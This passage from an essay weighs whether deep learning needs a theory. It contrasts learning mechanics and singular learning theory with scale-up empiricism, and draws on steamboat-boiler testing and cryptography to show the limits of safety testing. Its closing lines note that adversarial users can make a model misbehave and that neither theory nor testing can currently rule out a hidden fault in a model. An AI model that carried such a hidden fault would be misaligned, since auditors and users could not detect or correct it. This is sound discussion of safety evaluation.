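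Readers of Hoogland's post raised the objection Chan later made to learning mechanics. Ege Erdil asked for predictions about results nobody had seen yet. Another reader noted that the neural tangent kernel, which Hoogland had dismissed, had so far predicted more about real networks than singular learning theory had. Hoogland agreed that the post did not present enough evidence and promised more. Simon and colleagues think researchers in singular learning theory are pursuing the same goal as those in learning mechanics, with different tools.

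### What builders lose without a theory

Without a theory, engineers struggle to forecast what will happen outside the conditions they have tested. A fitted curve does not explain its own shape, so engineers cannot tell from it when the shape will change. Lourie and colleagues could not tell from small models whether pre-norm would stay ahead of post-norm at large scale, because both outcomes fitted the data. An empiricist can reply that engineers should increase the scale in steps and check each forecast against the next model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4's loss. This works well for loss but less well for abilities that appear suddenly, and it cannot help with the first model of a new kind. However, Hoogland warns that the wrong theory could lead researchers to neglect important parts of a problem.

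Without a theory, engineers also can't tell in advance when a recipe will fail. Zhao and colleagues attributed HybridNorm's divergence at 3 billion parameters to a known problem, but only after the runs had failed. Empiricists answer that engineers can run a trial at an intermediate size, which takes far less compute than a failed final run. Such a trial also catches failures that no theory of learning would cover, such as the rounding bug in Adam, but it would miss a problem that first appears at the largest size.

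The limits of measurement matter most for claims about safety. If a model passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure, an evaluator can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 0.03%. A rate that low could still mean up to 300 failures in a million uses. The calculation also assumes that real use resembles the tests, which is not true when someone is trying to make the model misbehave.

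Empiricists can point to other technologies that became safer through testing. A US law of 1852 required inspectors to test steamboat boilers above their working pressure. AI developers can similarly test models under harsher conditions than they expect, release them in stages and watch for problems. But boiler inspectors knew that pressure was the main thing to increase, while nobody knows which conditions are harshest for a language model.

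Cryptography is a closer comparison because it also involves an adversary. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* compares the field before its modern theory to alchemy. Designers then trusted ciphers they could not break themselves, but other people often broke them. Most modern systems still require trust because they rely on unproved assumptions that certain mathematical problems are hard, but theory lets cryptographers state those assumptions exactly and concentrate their attacks on them.

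Simon and colleagues hope learning mechanics will do something similar for AI by identifying the quantities that regulators and safety researchers should watch. Chan doubts this because a theory of averages over many parameters cannot show what a particular model has learned to do. An auditor would need to know this to rule out a hidden fault, and neither learning mechanics nor testing can currently reveal it.
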